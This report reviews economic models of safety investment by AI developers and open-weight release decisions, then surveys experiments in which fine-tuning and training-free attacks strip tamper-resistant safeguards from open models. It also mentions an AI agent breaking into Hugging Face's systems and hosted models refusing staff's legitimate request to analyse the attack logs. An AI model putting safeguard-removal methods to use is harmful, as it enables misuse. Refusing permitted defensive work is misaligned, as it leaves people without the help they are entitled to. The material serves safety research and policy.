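| Arrangement | Provider's examples | Their worth to each firm, in its own examples | Examples each firm adds | Total cost, where one provider example costs 1 |
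|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees per token | About 910 | 30 | 120 | About 24,900 |
| Subscription | 2,500 | 50 | 100 | 22,500 |
| Best for the industry | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 20,000 |

The provider invests almost three times as much under subscriptions, but the finished products are no safer, because in every case the firms do whatever further training is needed to reach their own target. The subscription only reduces the cost of reaching that target. It would make the products safer if the provider did enough training to exceed it.

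Tsoy's result does not directly apply to the flat monthly fee that many chatbot users pay, because the firm in Tsoy's model pays a fixed sum and also pays for the computing it uses.

### Why only one of the models backfires

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum on the firms never reduces the total amount of safety training. Tsoy says this differs from Laufer and colleagues' earlier result because they simplified costs and did not model competition and bargaining directly.

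Much of the difference between the two models comes from how the downstream company responds when the provider does less for safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same 0.25 of safety whatever it receives, so the finished product becomes less safe. A weak legal minimum then forces the specialist to make up part of the loss, and the provider profits from that extra work. In Tsoy's model, the firms aim for a particular total level of safety and fill any gap without being required to. A legal minimum therefore changes nothing unless it is above their target. If it is, the firms have to do more, and the provider can still earn higher fees by saving them some of that expense.

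It is unclear which response is more realistic. A bank with strict internal standards might work towards a fixed target, while a small company might add a standard filter and do nothing more. Neither paper tests its assumption against data on what companies spend. The backfiring result is therefore a reason to be careful with rules that apply only to downstream companies, but it is not good evidence that such rules reduce safety in practice.

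Tsoy's result is limited by its assumption that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. A strict minimum also reduces profits, and might lead firms to stop using the model or the provider to leave the market.

In Tsoy's model, moving part of the firms' existing liability for accidents to the provider leaves safety investment unchanged, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. Adding new liability increases investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly makes the whole business less profitable, and investment may fall.

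### Applying the models to free weights

Laufer and colleagues' model can be extended to free weights, though they do not do this themselves. A developer that gives its weights away gets little or none of the revenue from products built on them, so δ is close to zero. In the example with all the other numbers set to 1, the developer invests δ/2, which is 0.01 with a 2% share and zero with no share.

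The finished product would still be just as safe, because the specialist would keep all the revenue and raise safety to 0.5 by itself. The two companies' combined spending would double from 0.125 to 0.25, because one company would make all the safety improvements and each further improvement costs more than the last.

This result depends on safety costing both companies the same. If it costs the specialist four times as much, final safety is 0.3125 when the companies split revenue equally and 0.125 when the provider receives nothing. A higher cost for the specialist is probably more realistic for safeguards built during pretraining, since few downstream companies could afford to train a new model.

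The extension also changes the effect of regulation. A weak minimum safety standard for the specialist could not backfire, since the provider would have no investment to withdraw. A minimum standard for the provider would make it abandon the model, because the provider would have costs and no revenue. Gains from related products would give real developers some reason to stay.

In this extension, the provider's incentive to invest in safety depends on how it is paid, and access to the weights has no separate effect. A company that licensed its weights for a large share of sales would have the same incentive as one that hosted the model for that share. A company that offered free hosted access and gained nothing else from it would have the same incentive as one that gave its weights away.

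Tsoy names open-weight models as a subject for future work and sketches one case in an appendix. In this case, firms can use free weights if negotiations with the provider fail, which lowers the provider's fees but not its investment in safety. Firms that choose the free model generally end up with less total safety training, because they start from a basic level and pay for all further work themselves. The sketch takes that basic level as given, so it cannot show how much the publisher of the weights would invest.

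Tsoy's result on liability also depends on fees. A provider that gives its weights away has no access fee to raise, so it would have to bear any new liability itself. This is another reason liability could affect a publisher more than a host, though the publisher might respond by keeping its weights private.

### Where the assumptions fail

Both models assume that downstream companies want more safety. Companies often do want to prevent mistakes that embarrass them in front of customers, but they are less likely to want safeguards against misuse. If extra safety brought in no revenue, both companies in Laufer and colleagues' model would do only what the law required. Tsoy counts refusing to help with misconduct as a property that training can improve, but a firm in the model values those refusals only if failures cost it money.

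Tsoy also assumes that more safety training never makes the model less useful, since companies can mix in other examples to preserve its abilities. Customers who often meet unnecessary refusals may find the model less useful. Laufer and colleagues allow for a related conflict, in which improving safety makes improving performance more expensive. As this conflict grows, companies generally invest less in both, and sometimes choose one and neglect the other.

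Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic harm. It assumes that the number of accidents rises steadily with use and falls smoothly as training increases, which is reasonable for rude replies or bad advice but not for a single disaster that costs more than any company could pay.

The most serious problem with applying these economic models to open-weight AI is that they only let downstream parties add safety. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist's final safety level cannot be lower than the provider's, and in Tsoy's, firms cannot do a negative amount of training. But people who hold an AI model's weights can also take safety away, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Laufer and colleagues' specialist has no reason to do this because its revenue rises with safety, though a criminal does.

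### A missing choice

A model of durability would let the developer choose how expensive its safeguards are to remove. Suppose a user gains 1 from each unit of safety removed, and removing x units costs the user dx², where d is the durability of the safeguards. The user will remove 1/(2d) units. If the developer raises d from 1 to 2, the amount removed falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

The developer has to pay for that improvement, and the user who wants to remove the safeguards will not reward it. A developer could also make its model much safer using safeguards that are easy to remove. That might satisfy the honest firms in Tsoy's model while doing almost nothing to stop a determined attacker.

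As of October 2026, no published model appears to include this choice. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), the provider chooses how open to make its model and whether to comply with regulation. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study a laboratory that chooses how long the people who defend software can use a model before attackers get it. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) considers the timing of access together with how much liability the law should impose.

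Casper and colleagues write that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for the most advanced open-weight models, and that researchers who work on such safeguards take a large risk for a limited reward. The free-weights extension of Laufer and colleagues' model supports a similar conclusion, but it concerns the amount of safety a provider adds. How much a developer would pay to make that safety hard to remove is still an open question in economic theory.

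## Models of the decision to release weights

The free-weights extension of Laufer and colleagues' model suggests that a company that gives its weights away has little reason to invest in safety. It does not explain why a company that wants to make money would release its weights. Economists have begun to model this decision, and their answers matter for safeguards because a company that releases weights has reason to avoid any safeguard that threatens what it gains from doing so.

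### Commercial reasons to publish

Releasing weights for free can increase demand for a company's other products or services. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and also sells access to them through its cloud business. Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run downloaded models. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds that a free model can undercut a competitor's paid one or become the technical standard that other companies build around.

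A company that publishes the weights of a very large model may also keep much of its hosting income. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. It recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run the model, so most users will probably still pay a host.

A company that releases its model's weights can also learn from its users. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) point out that developers who fine-tune an open model often share their data and methods, and sometimes find safety flaws more efficiently than the company's own staff. The company can use this work to improve its next model, which may then attract more users.

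### Estimating the value of later gains

Jamison and Yu tried to measure how much these later gains matter. They collected monthly Hugging Face figures from July 2023 to October 2025 on 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI. In their two-stage model, each owner decides how open to make a model, and other developers then decide which model to build on. The number of developers who build on a model affects the quality of its successor.

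They scored openness by averaging six marks of 0, 0.5 or 1, for the weights, the licence, the training data, the architecture, how easily outsiders can fine-tune the model, and how easily they can run it. Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.92 and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.42. Every model in the data had downloadable weights and so received full marks for them. The study therefore concerns how much a company discloses and permits once it releases the weights, and is only indirectly relevant to the choice between releasing them and hosting the model.

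For most models, greater openness was associated with more adoption, but the association weakened as model quality rose and became negative above a quality score of about 0.43. The median score was 0.17 and the highest was 0.58. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models cost so much to run that potential adopters benefit less from openness. They also estimate that having 100 more developers build on a model was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in its successor's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, though they had data on only 62 pairs of models.

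In Jamison and Yu's model, a profit-maximising owner increases openness until the cost of a little more equals the immediate gain plus the expected later gain. Their main result is that later gains must explain why companies are as open as they are, because they estimate that immediate gains cover less than half of the immediate cost. Only Qwen showed a clear short-term return. The estimates for DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

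The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Nobody can observe what openness costs, so Jamison and Yu inferred it from companies' choices, assuming that companies cared only about immediate gains and that each adopter was worth 2.5 units. They then used the inferred cost to estimate an adopter's value and got 0.03, about an eightieth of what they had assumed. When they repeated the two steps to try to make the figures agree, the calculation became unstable. Later gains were still the larger part when they started from 1 or 5 units, but the main cost parameter was 0.0016 in one case and 211 in the other.

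The costs in this model come from imitation and help to rivals, not from misuse. Even so, if a company profits from openness mainly because many people fine-tune its AI model, a durable safeguard that makes harmless fine-tuning harder gives the company less reason to release the weights.

### Competition from a later entrant

Companies in the same market have made very different choices about openness. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this through competition. In its model, an established developer licenses a model to a company that builds an app with it. Greater openness makes fine-tuning cheaper, so the app company improves its product and pays more in fees as use grows. But openness also helps a rival developer, which enters in the second period and charges a low price.

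The established developer's only protection is that the app company has learned to work with its model and would have to start again with another. Xu and colleagues call the strength of this effect k, and it is a different mechanism from Jamison and Yu's. They doubt that use of the model does much to improve the developer's next one, partly because large developers often promise not to train on business customers' data. However, what hosted business customers share may be a poor guide to what people share about open models.

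The developer keeps its customer in the second period only if its first-period openness is at most k times first-period use. The table applies the model to the numbers used for several of Xu and colleagues' charts. The app company earns 5 per unit of use, the licence fee is either 2.50 or 0.50, and openness cannot exceed 1.50.

| Strength of the customer's learning (k) | Most profitable first-period openness | First-period fee | Developer's total profit | Customer's choice in the second period |
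|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 7.81 | Moves to the rival |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.50 | 7.92 | Stays |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 9.00 | Stays |

When learning is weak, the developer expects to lose the customer, so it opens the model fully and charges as much as it can in the meantime. When learning is a little stronger, it can keep the customer by holding back information that would help the rival. When learning is stronger still, it can be open again without losing the customer, and it cuts its price to encourage use.

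Xu and colleagues give OpenAI's paid models as an example of restricting openness and Meta's Llama as one of being open and cheap. Llama is a poor fit because the developer in their model earns income only from licence fees, so a company that charged nothing would earn nothing.

In this model, a law requiring full openness could reduce total welfare, because a developer with a strong hold on its customer might respond by giving up on the second period and raising its price in the first. With the numbers in the table, the law reduces total welfare only if k is between about 0.257 and about 0.267, the highest value the model's assumptions allow. Total welfare here excludes any harm from misuse.

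### How long openness will pay

If openness is a commercial choice, companies may abandon it when their circumstances change. Betker (2026) makes this argument from a practitioner's point of view in *Open Weight Durability*, where "durability" refers to whether companies will keep publishing weights, not to safeguards. Betker thinks open models do not pay for themselves at any company that currently releases them, and attributes their existence to heavy investment in AI, prestige, light regulation and the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic hold over everyone else. Betker argues that a Chinese laboratory that overtook those two would probably stop publishing its best weights, and that Meta favoured openness when it was behind and retreated when it seemed to be ahead.

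Betker's view is an informed opinion without data, but it fits Jamison and Yu's finding that openness tends to fall as a model approaches the best available. It fits less well with their explanation of why companies publish weights. Betker accepts that outside developers once gave publishers valuable tools, but doubts that this still matters much, since most models now work with the same software. Jamison and Yu could reply that shared training data and reports of faults still help a publisher. Betker considers Nvidia's motive more dependable, because Nvidia sells processors and gains whenever people have good models to run on them.

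A company that may stop releasing weights next year has less future income from openness to protect, so it has less reason to spend money on safeguards for the weights it releases now.

### A legal threshold for openness

Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, give open-source models exemptions, so the legal definition of "open" can affect what companies release. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies a regulator that sets a minimum level of openness and a penalty for falling below it. A developer chooses how open to make its model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a specialist then decides how much to improve it. Openness makes the specialist's work cheaper, while the developer gives up fees but gains some reputation.

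As an illustration, suppose the developer would receive half the revenue from a closed model, the reputational gain from a fully open one is worth 15% of revenue, and running the model costs 1%. If the model starts with a performance of 0.1, the developer earns 0.049 by keeping it closed and 0.042 by meeting a threshold of 0.5, so a penalty of 0.01 is enough to make the developer comply. The specialist then raises performance to 0.29, whereas it would have done nothing with a closed model.

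The same rule fails when the base model is ten times as good. The developer would lose money by meeting the threshold, so it keeps the model closed and pays any penalty up to 0.49. If the penalty is higher, it withdraws the model.

Qiu and colleagues also let the two companies renegotiate their shares of the revenue, which makes compliance easier. In their simulations, some rules then leave both companies better off if the base model is weak. If it is strong, an effective rule mostly moves income from the developer to the specialist.

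In this model, the specialist invests effort in performance. The model does not include safeguards, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would also have to consider safety risks. A legal reward for openness could therefore lead companies to release more weights without giving them any reason to build safeguards into them.

### The developer's share of the harm

Commey's model does include harm. The developer can keep its AI model under controlled access, give selected defenders an early copy before publishing, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Its payoff from each policy is π − χJ, where π is profit, J is the total harm over time (with later harm counting for less), and χ is the share of that harm the developer bears, for instance through liability or lost business.

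Commey states this payoff but works out only which policy is best for society. The payoff implies that the developer will publish if the extra profit is greater than χ times the extra harm.

Hosting a model protects a company's subscriptions, its data about users and its control over products built on the model, so the company may restrict access more than it should if it ignores what outside defenders would gain from having the weights. A company that wants its technology to spread may instead publish the weights too readily, because other people suffer most of the harm from misuse. The table shows one hypothetical company of each kind, each bearing 10% of the harm.

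| | Profit | Benefit to others | Harm | Developer's payoff | Value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A hosts | 30 | 10 | 5 | 29.5 | 35 |
| Company A publishes | 20 | 40 | 15 | 18.5 | 45 |
| Company B hosts | 10 | 10 | 5 | 9.5 | 15 |
| Company B publishes | 20 | 20 | 60 | 14 | −20 |

Company A hosts its model, although society would be better off if it released the weights. Company B releases the weights of a more dangerous model, although society would be better off if it did not. If the companies were liable for more than about 18% of the harm, Company B would host its model instead. Liability would also give Company A one more reason not to release its weights, so it would correct only Company B's decision.

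### When a safeguard is worth its cost

The same payoff can show when a developer will add a safeguard. Suppose, again for illustration, that a safeguard costs the developer 7 in work and in users lost to less restricted models. If nobody can remove the safeguard, it prevents harm worth 20 and saves the developer 20χ, so the developer adds it only if χ is greater than 0.35.

Now suppose users can easily remove the safeguard, so it prevents only 5 of harm. Even a developer that bore all the harm would spend 7 to save 5, so no value of χ up to 1 justifies the safeguard.

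Making the safeguard durable prevents a further 15 of harm, so durability is worth at most 15χ to the developer. It is worth less here, because a developer that would otherwise have added no safeguard must also recover the original 7.

| Share of harm the developer bears (χ) | Saving from a durable safeguard (20χ) | Upper limit on the value of durability (15χ) | Most the developer would spend on durability, beyond the original 7 |
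|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 7 | 5.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 1.00 | 20 | 15 | 13 |

Society would gain from spending up to 13 on durability. A developer that bears half the harm would spend no more than 3, and one that bears a third would spend nothing. Liability is one way to close this gap, and reducing the safeguard's cost to the developer is another. If engineers cut that cost from 7 to 4, for example by making the safeguard annoy fewer users, the minimum χ for a durable safeguard would fall from 0.35 to 0.20.

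### What removable safeguards still achieve

The example may be too pessimistic about safeguards that users can remove, since many people who would misuse a model will not bother to remove them. In Commey's model, safeguards on published weights have no effect on skilled adversaries, but they prevent some casual misuse. They also hinder legitimate defensive work. In the baseline case, Commey assumes that they stop 62% of casual misuse and make defenders 13% less effective.

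In a simplified version of the model, safeguards are worthwhile if the misuse they prevent outweighs the friction and any other lost benefits, after allowing for differences in permanent harm. With the baseline numbers, and with defence and harm weighted equally, safeguards prevent misuse worth 0.38 a year but weaken defence by 0.20 and reduce other benefits by 0.06. All these figures are assumptions, and no one has measured the deterrence or the friction.

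If the 62% figure held in the earlier example, a removable safeguard would still prevent 12.4 of the 20 in harm. A developer would then add it if χ were greater than about 0.56. Making it durable would prevent only another 7.6, so durability would be worth at most 7.6χ. A developer therefore has less commercial reason to improve a simple safeguard the more casual misuse it already deters.

However, this deterrence may not last. Once a skilled user has removed the safeguards and shared the altered weights, a casual user can download that copy with no extra effort. Commey's model keeps the proportion of users who are deterred fixed after release, so it may overstate what removable safeguards achieve over several years.

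Safeguards can also cause serious friction for legitimate users. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commey recounts that the commercial hosted models they tried refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Because the refusals came from hosted models, the case doesn't show how much friction safeguards cause in published ones. But it suggests why a publisher might worry that strong safeguards would drive away legitimate users.

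### Giving defenders a head start

Giving defenders early access is an option between withholding a model and releasing it to everyone at once. Landolt and colleagues model this option for software security. In their model, an attacker must find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. A defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. Each week, a side's chance of completing its current step depends on the AI model it can use.

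When the attacker and defender used the same model, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the defender's losses barely changed. When only the defender had Mythos and the attacker had to use the previous model, the frequency fell to 0.26.

In Landolt and colleagues' model, the laboratory weighs the defender's losses against the cost of delaying release. For Mythos, with two software flaws to fix, the laboratory's best choice was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. Some early access was best in 80% to 95% of random variations for each of the four AI model releases they studied. Anthropic ran such a programme, Project Glasswing, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before Mythos became public.

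The exact length is highly uncertain because Landolt and colleagues had no data on what delay costs a laboratory. They also took the success rates for each step from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1.

In Landolt and colleagues' model, the laboratory also counts all of the defender's losses as its own, as if χ were 1. A company that bore only a tenth of those losses would act as though delay cost ten times as much, and would choose a shorter period or none. Landolt and colleagues recognise that a laboratory's choice might not be the best one for society.

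Early access helps only if defenders use it in time. Commey calculates the chance that a typical defender will have protection in place before the model becomes public and before adversaries obtain a substitute elsewhere:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the yearly rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of early access in years. With Commey's baseline values (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95), 168 days of early access gives a 58% chance. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (λ = 4), a full year gives only 11%, and extending it further would add almost nothing.

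Commey compared all four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best for society in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases, almost level with weights with safeguards.

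Early access reduces the harm attackers can do by giving defenders time to fix flaws. It offers less protection against people using the model for fraud or to develop biological weapons, where there may be no patch to install. A developer that publishes the weights when the early-access period ends still has to decide beforehand how hard its safeguards should be to remove.

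## Fine-tuning tests of safeguards added after pretraining

Most experiments on making safeguards hard to remove involve safeguards that developers add after pretraining, when the model already has most of its knowledge. Several teams have reported defences that survived long fine-tuning attacks, but other teams have since broken most of the ones they tested.

### How a durability experiment works

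Researchers take two copies of the same model, add the defence to one, and leave the other with its ordinary safety training. They then attack both copies in the same way and compare the results. Without the undefended copy, a low harmfulness score could mean either that the defence was strong or that the attack was weak.

In tests published in May 2026, for example, Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 9,000 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Training covered the full set three times in batches of eight, which took 3,375 steps. The researchers saved the model at 21 points during training and gave each saved version 1,000 harmful requests that it had not trained on. A separate AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be to the person asking, and the researchers used the average score as their measure of the model's harmfulness.

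They also gave each version 600 general questions to check that it was still useful, because an attack that removes a model's refusals can also damage its other abilities. When the *TamperBench* team looked for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, regardless of such damage, the version they found scored 18% on a test of knowledge and reasoning, down from the original model's 59%. A model that badly damaged may agree to help with a crime but give worthless advice. For its main results, the team therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's score by no more than a tenth of its original value.

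Some defences try to remove dangerous knowledge instead of strengthening refusals. Researchers usually test these with multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, on which a model without the knowledge should do no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues found that scores on this test were sometimes unrelated to whether the model had lost the knowledge, and that "unlearned" information often remained in the model in an easily recoverable form.

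### Training a model to resist training

Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights slightly to make the desired answers more likely. Tamper-resistant training tries to make these steps unproductive for an attacker. It may set the weights so that each step makes little progress towards harmful answers, or so that such progress damages the model's other abilities.

RepNoise, a 2024 method, takes the first approach. It trains a model so that the model's internal activity looks like random noise when processing harmful material. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that attacks with a high learning rate could break the defence.

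TAR, the method proposed in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, starts in a similar way and then adds a rehearsal. The developer's program runs a simulated fine-tuning attack, measures how unsafe the model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Zloczower and colleagues write the general form of such a defence as a quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

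L(θ) + λR(θ′)

Here θ denotes the weights that the developer will release, and θ′ denotes the weights after the simulated attack. L measures how far the released model falls short in safety and usefulness, and R measures how far the attacked model falls short of what the developer wants from it. The number λ sets how much resistance to attack counts relative to everything else. Raising it may make the model harder to attack, but may also worsen its ordinary performance.

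TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. They called it the first method to withstand testing as rigorous as theirs. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps".

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences, including these two. Twelve are mainly meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three, including SEAM, are meant to make harmful training ruin the model's general abilities. All 15 are designed for a limited range of attacks. For example, some prepare the model for small changes to its weights, and others for a short simulated attack. Enough further training may move the weights beyond the range the developer prepared for.

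### Repeating the original tests

In 2024, Qi and colleagues broke two defences, RepNoise and TAR, just by changing the random seed. They used defended models released by the methods' developers, and mostly kept to the kinds of attack that the developers claimed their methods could withstand.

For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues kept the original code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples and ran the attack five times. The original program had always put the examples in the same order, so its result could not show how much depended on chance.

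The results also depended on the training software, slight adjustments to the training settings, and the standard wording around each test question. The attacks on TAR lasted 1,000 steps, a fifth of the number its developers had reported it could withstand.

Qi and colleagues mainly argued that a defence can easily look much stronger than it is, even when its developers have tested it in good faith. They did not conclude that durable safeguards are impossible or that these two methods are useless.

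### Searching for the best attack

*TamperBench*, released in February 2026, searched for the most harmful attack settings instead of using a few chosen attacks. It tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of attack. For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model's loss of ability stayed within a set limit. For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1.

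Five of the 21 were defended versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR did best, lowering the score under the worst attack by 0.12. However, before any attack, the TAR model got only about 18% on the knowledge and reasoning test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About eight percentage points of that gap arose because the TAR model did not give its answers in the requested format.

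The team also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and added each to three models. Four of them changed average harmfulness under malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on two of the models. Two others cut the Llama models' test scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the attacks still raised average harmfulness to at least 0.70.

Most of these models had at most 8 billion weights. In a preliminary test with one kind of attack, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version, so larger size did not seem to offer protection.

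*TamperBench* measured whether models refused, so its results are less informative about defences that remove knowledge. TAR's developers mainly tried to restrict dangerous knowledge and, according to Qi and colleagues, claimed only marginal success with refusals. The 2024 re-test is therefore better evidence about TAR's main claim.

### Attacks that need no training

Fine-tuning is only one way to get past a safeguard. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two well-known attacks that involve no further training. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to requests from the standard BeaverTails collection, before and after the stronger attack. It also shows the model's score on a general-knowledge test before the attack.

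| Version of the model | Harmful answers with no attack | Harmful answers after the attack | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 85% | 68% |
| With SEAM | 2% | 73% | 63% |
| With TAR | 5% | 26% | 47% |

Both defences made the model safer when it was not attacked. SEAM offered little protection against attacks. TAR offered more, but it cut the model's general-knowledge score by almost a third. Kuo and colleagues also report inconsistent failure rates for TAR on another collection of requests, with 33% in one experiment and 77% in another.

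SEAM and TAR make it harder to teach a model harmful behaviour. Kuo and colleagues argue that an attacker often doesn't need to do this, because the model has usually picked up harmful knowledge in pretraining and the attacker only has to get past its refusals. They also proposed an extra defence against the stronger attack. Adding it to TAR gave the best overall protection in their tests, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 43% of requests, compared with 77% for the undefended model, and the training-free attack succeeded on 67%, compared with 99%.

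### Continuing the same attack

Zloczower and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to be inventive. They added each of six defences to four models and ran the same fine-tuning attack at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total. In every run, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on the scale from 0 to 1.

The models became more harmful in all 72 runs, but this is weaker evidence than it may appear because one of the increases was only 0.022. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. The defences made almost no difference on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate. After three passes through the data, the six defended versions scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended version scored 0.528.

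Other models gave more varied results at the highest learning rate:

| Model and defence | Harmfulness during the attack | General ability during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with Vaccine | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| Qwen3 with VAA | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
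| Zephyr with VAA | Never exceeded 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

VAA, which gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model handles worst, was the only defence that kept harmfulness low throughout, and it did so on only one model. It also lowered Zephyr's general ability score at release from 0.664 to 0.425. On Qwen3, VAA partly succeeded in another way, by leaving the attacker with a much less capable model.

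Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with a single set of harmful examples. They did not test RepNoise or other defences that scramble a model's internal activity on harmful material. They also cannot tell whether VAA would have protected Zephyr against an even longer attack.

### Why a fixed budget makes a defence look stronger

If a defence delays an attack by 1,000 fine-tuning steps and then fails, it would show almost complete protection in a 500-step test but almost none in a 3,000-step test. Anyone who later downloads the weights can train for longer than either test did.

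*TamperBench* shows how testing only against a weak attack can make a defence look far more effective than it is. It used a weakened attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. This attack raised the harmfulness score of undefended Qwen3-8B to 0.56. With Booster, a defence tuned against this attack, the score was only 0.07. Under the full-strength version of the attack, the model with the same defence scored at least 0.82.

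Training a safeguard against longer simulated attacks does not solve this problem, because an attacker can still fine-tune for longer. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that a safeguard has to withstand larger attack budgets than those the developer used to build and test it.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters, because one who fails can try again with different settings. When Kuo and colleagues applied their stronger attack to SEAM with one randomly chosen setting, it succeeded on 4% of the BeaverTails requests. With the best single setting from a small trial, it succeeded on 58%. When they tried all 96 settings and counted a request as answered if any of them worked, it succeeded on 73%.

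### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Casper and colleagues compared developers' reports about their defences with other researchers' findings. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but in tests by other teams, the best defences withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Attackers could usually undo the most advanced safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

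Part of this gap may come only from measuring some attacks in examples and others in steps. At 32 examples per step, a 300-step attack processes 9,600 examples, close to the 10,000 in RepNoise's original claim. The gap is clearer for TAR, whose developers reported resistance in steps. TAR's gap also fits the 2024 re-test, in which Qi and colleagues kept the length of the attack within the range TAR's developers had claimed.

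Even the larger figures might not deter a serious attacker. At the low prices that Casper and colleagues give, requiring 3,000 steps instead of 300 would add very little to the attacker's costs, unless the attacker also needed scarce data or expert help to choose the settings.

### What the defences may still achieve

Developers of these methods can fairly reply that the re-tests set a higher standard than many of the methods were designed to meet. Several defences in *TamperBench* were built for weaker attackers, and some of them worked against a weaker attack. For example, besides the Booster result, a version of TAR lowered the harmfulness score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22.

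Some defences also reduce accidental damage from fine-tuning. *TamperBench* reports that after fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.35 without a defence and 0.26 with one called CRL. CRL made no difference to the average result of malicious attacks.

Qi and colleagues accept that the methods they broke may still make attacks harder in some cases. The main obstacle may be skill, since computing is cheap. If the usual settings fail, a novice may give up, while an expert will try others. But a novice can also download an expert's altered copy, so the value of delaying novices depends on how soon someone shares a copy and how easy it is to find.

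*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) introduced PATCHER, which, like TAR, trains a model against simulated attacks. TAR runs a new attack for every adjustment to the model, so simulating long attacks takes a lot of compute. PATCHER runs one attack of 300 steps, records how far the attack moved the weights, and reuses that record for the next 1,000 adjustments.

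Most tests of PATCHER used a model with 1.5 billion weights and attacks of 2,000 steps, in which a fifth of the training examples were harmful. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers after these attacks, averaged over five runs. Each row uses attack data from a different collection.

| Source of the harmful attack data | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
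| BeaverTails, which PATCHER also used in its rehearsals | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

PATCHER helped a great deal when the attack used the same kind of data as the rehearsals, but hardly at all when the attack used Toxic-DPO. Its protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. The extra burden on the developer is modest, since PATCHER took 1.55 to 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, depending on how the team ran it.

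These figures call for caution because they come from the team that built PATCHER, and the first results for RepNoise and TAR were also encouraging. TAR's result in the table is another reason for caution. It did much worse than ordinary safety training, which may mean that it is a poor defence against these attacks, or that a rival team did not find the best way to use it.

### Paying for durability that outsiders cannot verify

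A developer willing to pay for durability cannot be sure of getting it. In the earlier example based on Commey's model, durability was worth at most 7.5 to a developer that bore half the harm, assuming the work to achieve it succeeded. If the developer thinks the work has only a one-in-five chance of succeeding, it is worth at most 1.5.

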